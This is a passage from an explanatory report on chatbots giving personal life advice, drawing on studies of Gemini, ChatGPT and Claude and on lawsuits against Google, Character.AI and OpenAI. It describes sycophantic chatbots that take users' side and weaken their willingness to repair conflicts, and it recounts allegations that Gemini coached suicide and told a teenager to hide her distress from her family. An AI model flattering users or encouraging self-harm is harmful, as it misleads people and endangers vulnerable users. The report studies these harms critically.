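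Gemini has become more personal too. Iason Gabriel, the Google DeepMind ethicist who led the 2024 work on assistants, said in Google Workspace's March 2025 interview that an assistant could "help us on this life journey". He was describing a possible future and does not set product plans. But in February 2026 the company said AI had become a "helpful, proactive partner" during the previous year.

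In that February report, Google named child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information as key areas of its content policies. An ordinary question about a friendship or a career falls outside all of them, so the wedding prompt would be an ordinary thing to ask Gemini. Google also reported progress on some of the dangers its researchers had described. It said that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic. It also said that Google had added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it monitors, building on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. Its experts were studying relationships and users' mental wellbeing.

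Users can let Gemini draw on other data, such as their email, through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Someone asking about the wedding might no longer need to explain who the friend is. Users can choose which sources to connect, hold conversations without personalisation and have their activity deleted automatically. These settings give users some control over their privacy but do much less about dependence, because the people most likely to come to depend on an adviser that knows them well are also the least likely to switch the feature off.

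## What later studies and court cases show about life advice from chatbots

In 2022 Google's safety experts could only predict how life advice from chatbots would affect people. Researchers can now study the effects directly because asking for such advice has become common. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 68 per cent said they had asked AI for advice, and 33 per cent said they had used it as a companion.

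Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Chatbots may make people lonely, lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both. The survey recorded loneliness and chatbot use at the same time, so it can't separate these explanations, as Gallup's researchers acknowledged. The link also concerns people who used AI as a friend, not the much larger group who had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the advice-seekers had somebody else they could have asked.

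### Well-being

The most direct test of life advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and how they felt.

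About 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60 per cent of the hobby group. The problem group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Between 6 and 8 per cent of people in each group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a screening threshold.

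So the advice was neither better nor worse for people than a chat about hobbies. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better with a friend's advice or with none. The researchers also blocked potentially harmful replies, and 22 people would otherwise have received at least one. That is less than 1 per cent of the sample, but a similar rate among Gemini's 900 million users would mean millions of people. Luettgau and colleagues cautioned that a single conversation with members of the general public reveals little about vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for months.

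Some trials have found benefits. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, a 2025 experiment, people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot for a few minutes felt happier than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. The researchers measured happiness at the time, so the result doesn't conflict with the British trial, which found no lasting benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reported gains in well-being among students who had access to an app called Flourish for six weeks, though the researchers called their evidence preliminary. Because Flourish was built to improve well-being, the result is more relevant to specialised coaching products than to someone asking a general chatbot about a wedding.

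People who judge the advice itself often prefer the chatbot's. *When AI Gives Advice* comprised two studies with 210 participants in total. Experts compared AI answers with the most popular advice on Reddit, a discussion site, and ranked the AI answers higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Scale AI's workers were making similar judgments for Google in 2023. The British trial suggests that high scores of this kind are not enough, because a user can follow advice that reads well and feel no better a few weeks later.

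### Sycophancy

Advice can also harm someone other than the person who asks for it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants on advice about personal conflicts. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which readily took their side, or one that did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced they were right. They also trusted their chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

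The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain the effect. Such a reply to the user in Google's wedding prompt might reassure her that a true friend would understand, without mentioning how the bride would feel.

This study is the clearest experimental evidence of harm, but it compares one kind of AI advice with another, so it is evidence against sycophantic chatbots more than against chatbots in general. It measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. The "dependence" in the title refers to people's stated willingness to return, which is much weaker than a reliance that someone finds hard to give up.

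Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. But Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) objected in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people like to argue. For a fairer comparison, they had participants chat live by text with either ChatGPT or another participant before deciding how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity.

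ChatGPT was still more sycophantic. It endorsed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. The humans hardly ever challenged anyone outright either (3 per cent of conversations), so the difference was mostly that they said less. They wrote about 65 words per conversation, and ChatGPT wrote 525. Participants noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with them but still found it more trustworthy and rational than the human advisers. The humans, however, were strangers recruited online. A close friend, who knows the person and will have to live with the consequences, would probably compare better with ChatGPT.

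### Agency

Maier and colleagues also included a group who received no advice, so their trial is a rare test of whether a chatbot changes what people do. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the evidence that ChatGPT had no effect was weak, so it may have made people slightly less generous.

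The researchers also asked ChatGPT, outside any conversation with a participant, how it would divide the money. It gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to participants, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. ChatGPT had adapted to the people it was talking to. Sycophancy may therefore protect one part of a person's agency while weakening the other. An adviser that comes round to the user's view is not steering them, but people who only hear their own opinion repeated have fewer ideas to consider.

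The donation result seems to conflict with the British trial, in which three quarters of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice. But that figure is self-reported, and some people may have followed advice to do what they were already inclined to do. Luettgau and colleagues were more worried that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. This looks like misplaced trust, although people with the most severe problems followed the advice least often, at 62 per cent. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites another experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons, so users evidently still exercise some judgment.

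People can follow advice without losing agency. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried to measure something closer to a loss of agency. Its researchers used automated analysis to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for "disempowerment", which they used to mean that a user comes to believe false things about reality, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

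About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The researchers calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risk was highest in personal subjects, such as relationships, and very low in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Some users had Claude write entire personal messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Someone using the wedding prompt could easily do the same.

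Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. That is a problem for any developer who relies on users' approval to decide which advice is good.

The study did not compare chatbot advice with human advice, and friends also write difficult messages for each other. It mostly counted potential harm, and found lower rates of harm that seemed to have happened. Transcripts also usually end before the user acts. None of these studies tested the experts' main prediction about agency, that people who take a chatbot's advice for months or years get worse at making their own decisions.

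### Dependence

Testing whether people become dependent on a chatbot takes longer than one conversation. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, and to use text or one of two voices.

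The people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The lower dependence doesn't fit the simplest version of the experts' warning, that talking about one's life leads to attachment. The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, were more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But participants decided how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so this finding has the same weakness as Gallup's. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

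*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) examined more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for much of the most emotional use. A survey cited in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) also suggests that strong attachment is uncommon. Fewer than 10 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

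Attachment is more common among people who already use AI for emotional support. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) studied 1,000 such adults in the United States. More than half had sought advice about other people, and 31 per cent considered AI a friend, according to the university's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Still, 59 per cent would rather talk to friends or family. More than a third complained that their chatbot agreed with them too much.

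*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports another 28-day trial, which tested whether chatbots displace other people. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would choose an AI, a human, both or neither to talk to about personal issues. Using ChatGPT for emotional support shifted their preferences towards AI, even when the researchers had assigned the topic. This is the best experimental support for the idea that people get used to confiding in a chatbot. But since participants could choose both, some might have added a chatbot as a confidant without giving up the people they already talked to.

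*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI's companion chatbots and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Surveying the same people twice is better than surveying them once, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to have a companion, and almost two thirds of the participants didn't return. The findings about companionship also can't be applied directly to someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for help with a decision.

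A researcher interviewed by KRDO said that feeling like a burden to others predicted dependent AI use among young people better than loneliness or number of friends, which barely predicted it. If that is right, a user might turn to a chatbot to spare friends who would have been glad to help, and looking for isolated users would miss many of those at risk.

### The lawsuits over Gemini

The trials mostly avoided people in crisis, for good ethical reasons. The most serious harms have come to light in court cases, but a complaint gives only one side's account, and a single case can't show how common a harm is.

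In March 2026 the family of a 36-year-old man who had died in Florida sued Google. They alleged that his use of Gemini had become a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide", according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Google promised to improve Gemini's safeguards and said the chatbot had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. No court had ruled on the claims when Google announced the improvements the following month.

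Google said that Gemini would show a redesigned "Help is available" feature when a conversation suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, and that the option to contact professional help would stay visible for the rest of the conversation. It also said it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. The training is probably the more important change. Google said the man had already received several referrals, and making them more prominent would not address whatever else Gemini had told him. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics programme at Santa Clara University, told KQED he wanted proof that developers were using clinically validated guidelines.

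Like the limits Google had placed on Bard, these safeguards do little to prevent dependence.

The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina filed another suit against Google in November 2026. *Emma v. Google* (2026), an account by their lawyers at EdTech Law Center, alleges that Gemini told the girl she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She had come across Gemini through Google's search engine on a school computer and, according to the complaint, was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. The complaint also alleges that Google's executives knew the version of Gemini they released in December 2025 was dangerous but rushed it out to gain on competitors. The case is now in federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide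 Plot*.

These are also allegations. If they are accurate, the case is very different from ordinary advice, but the girl was using a general product, much as other people do when they ask about homework or a quarrel, and did not go looking for a companion. Her parents' claims include one under California's new law on companion chatbots, so the court may have to consider whether a general assistant can count as a companion because of how someone uses it.

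### Character.AI and other cases

Google was also sued because of its ties to Character.AI. In October 2024, soon after Google's licensing deal with the company, Megan Garcia sued both companies and Character.AI's two founders. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the parties later settled and that other families brought similar suits. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the boy's death or whether Google shared responsibility.

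Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company also cited high development costs. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction, with a starting bid of $20 million from Disney. A bankruptcy filing like this normally pauses lawsuits against the company, but does not automatically pause those against other defendants, such as Google.

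The bankruptcy also raised the problem that a chatbot company may have to sell what users have confided to its chatbot. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reported that a group of state attorneys general asked the judge to ensure that any sale of Character.AI's data would protect minors and users' privacy.

The Character.AI suits involve chatbots that people used as companions, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot that helps someone turn down a wedding invitation. A suit against OpenAI is closer to ordinary advice. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* does not describe him using the chatbot as a companion or romantic partner.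 If his account is true, he was harmed because he trusted bad advice, and a more accurate chatbot would have prevented it.

Juries have so far ruled more on social media than on chatbots. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a social media addiction case. The plaintiffs' lawyers focused on product design, which let them avoid a law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Families suing over chatbots are making similar arguments, but they will still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.
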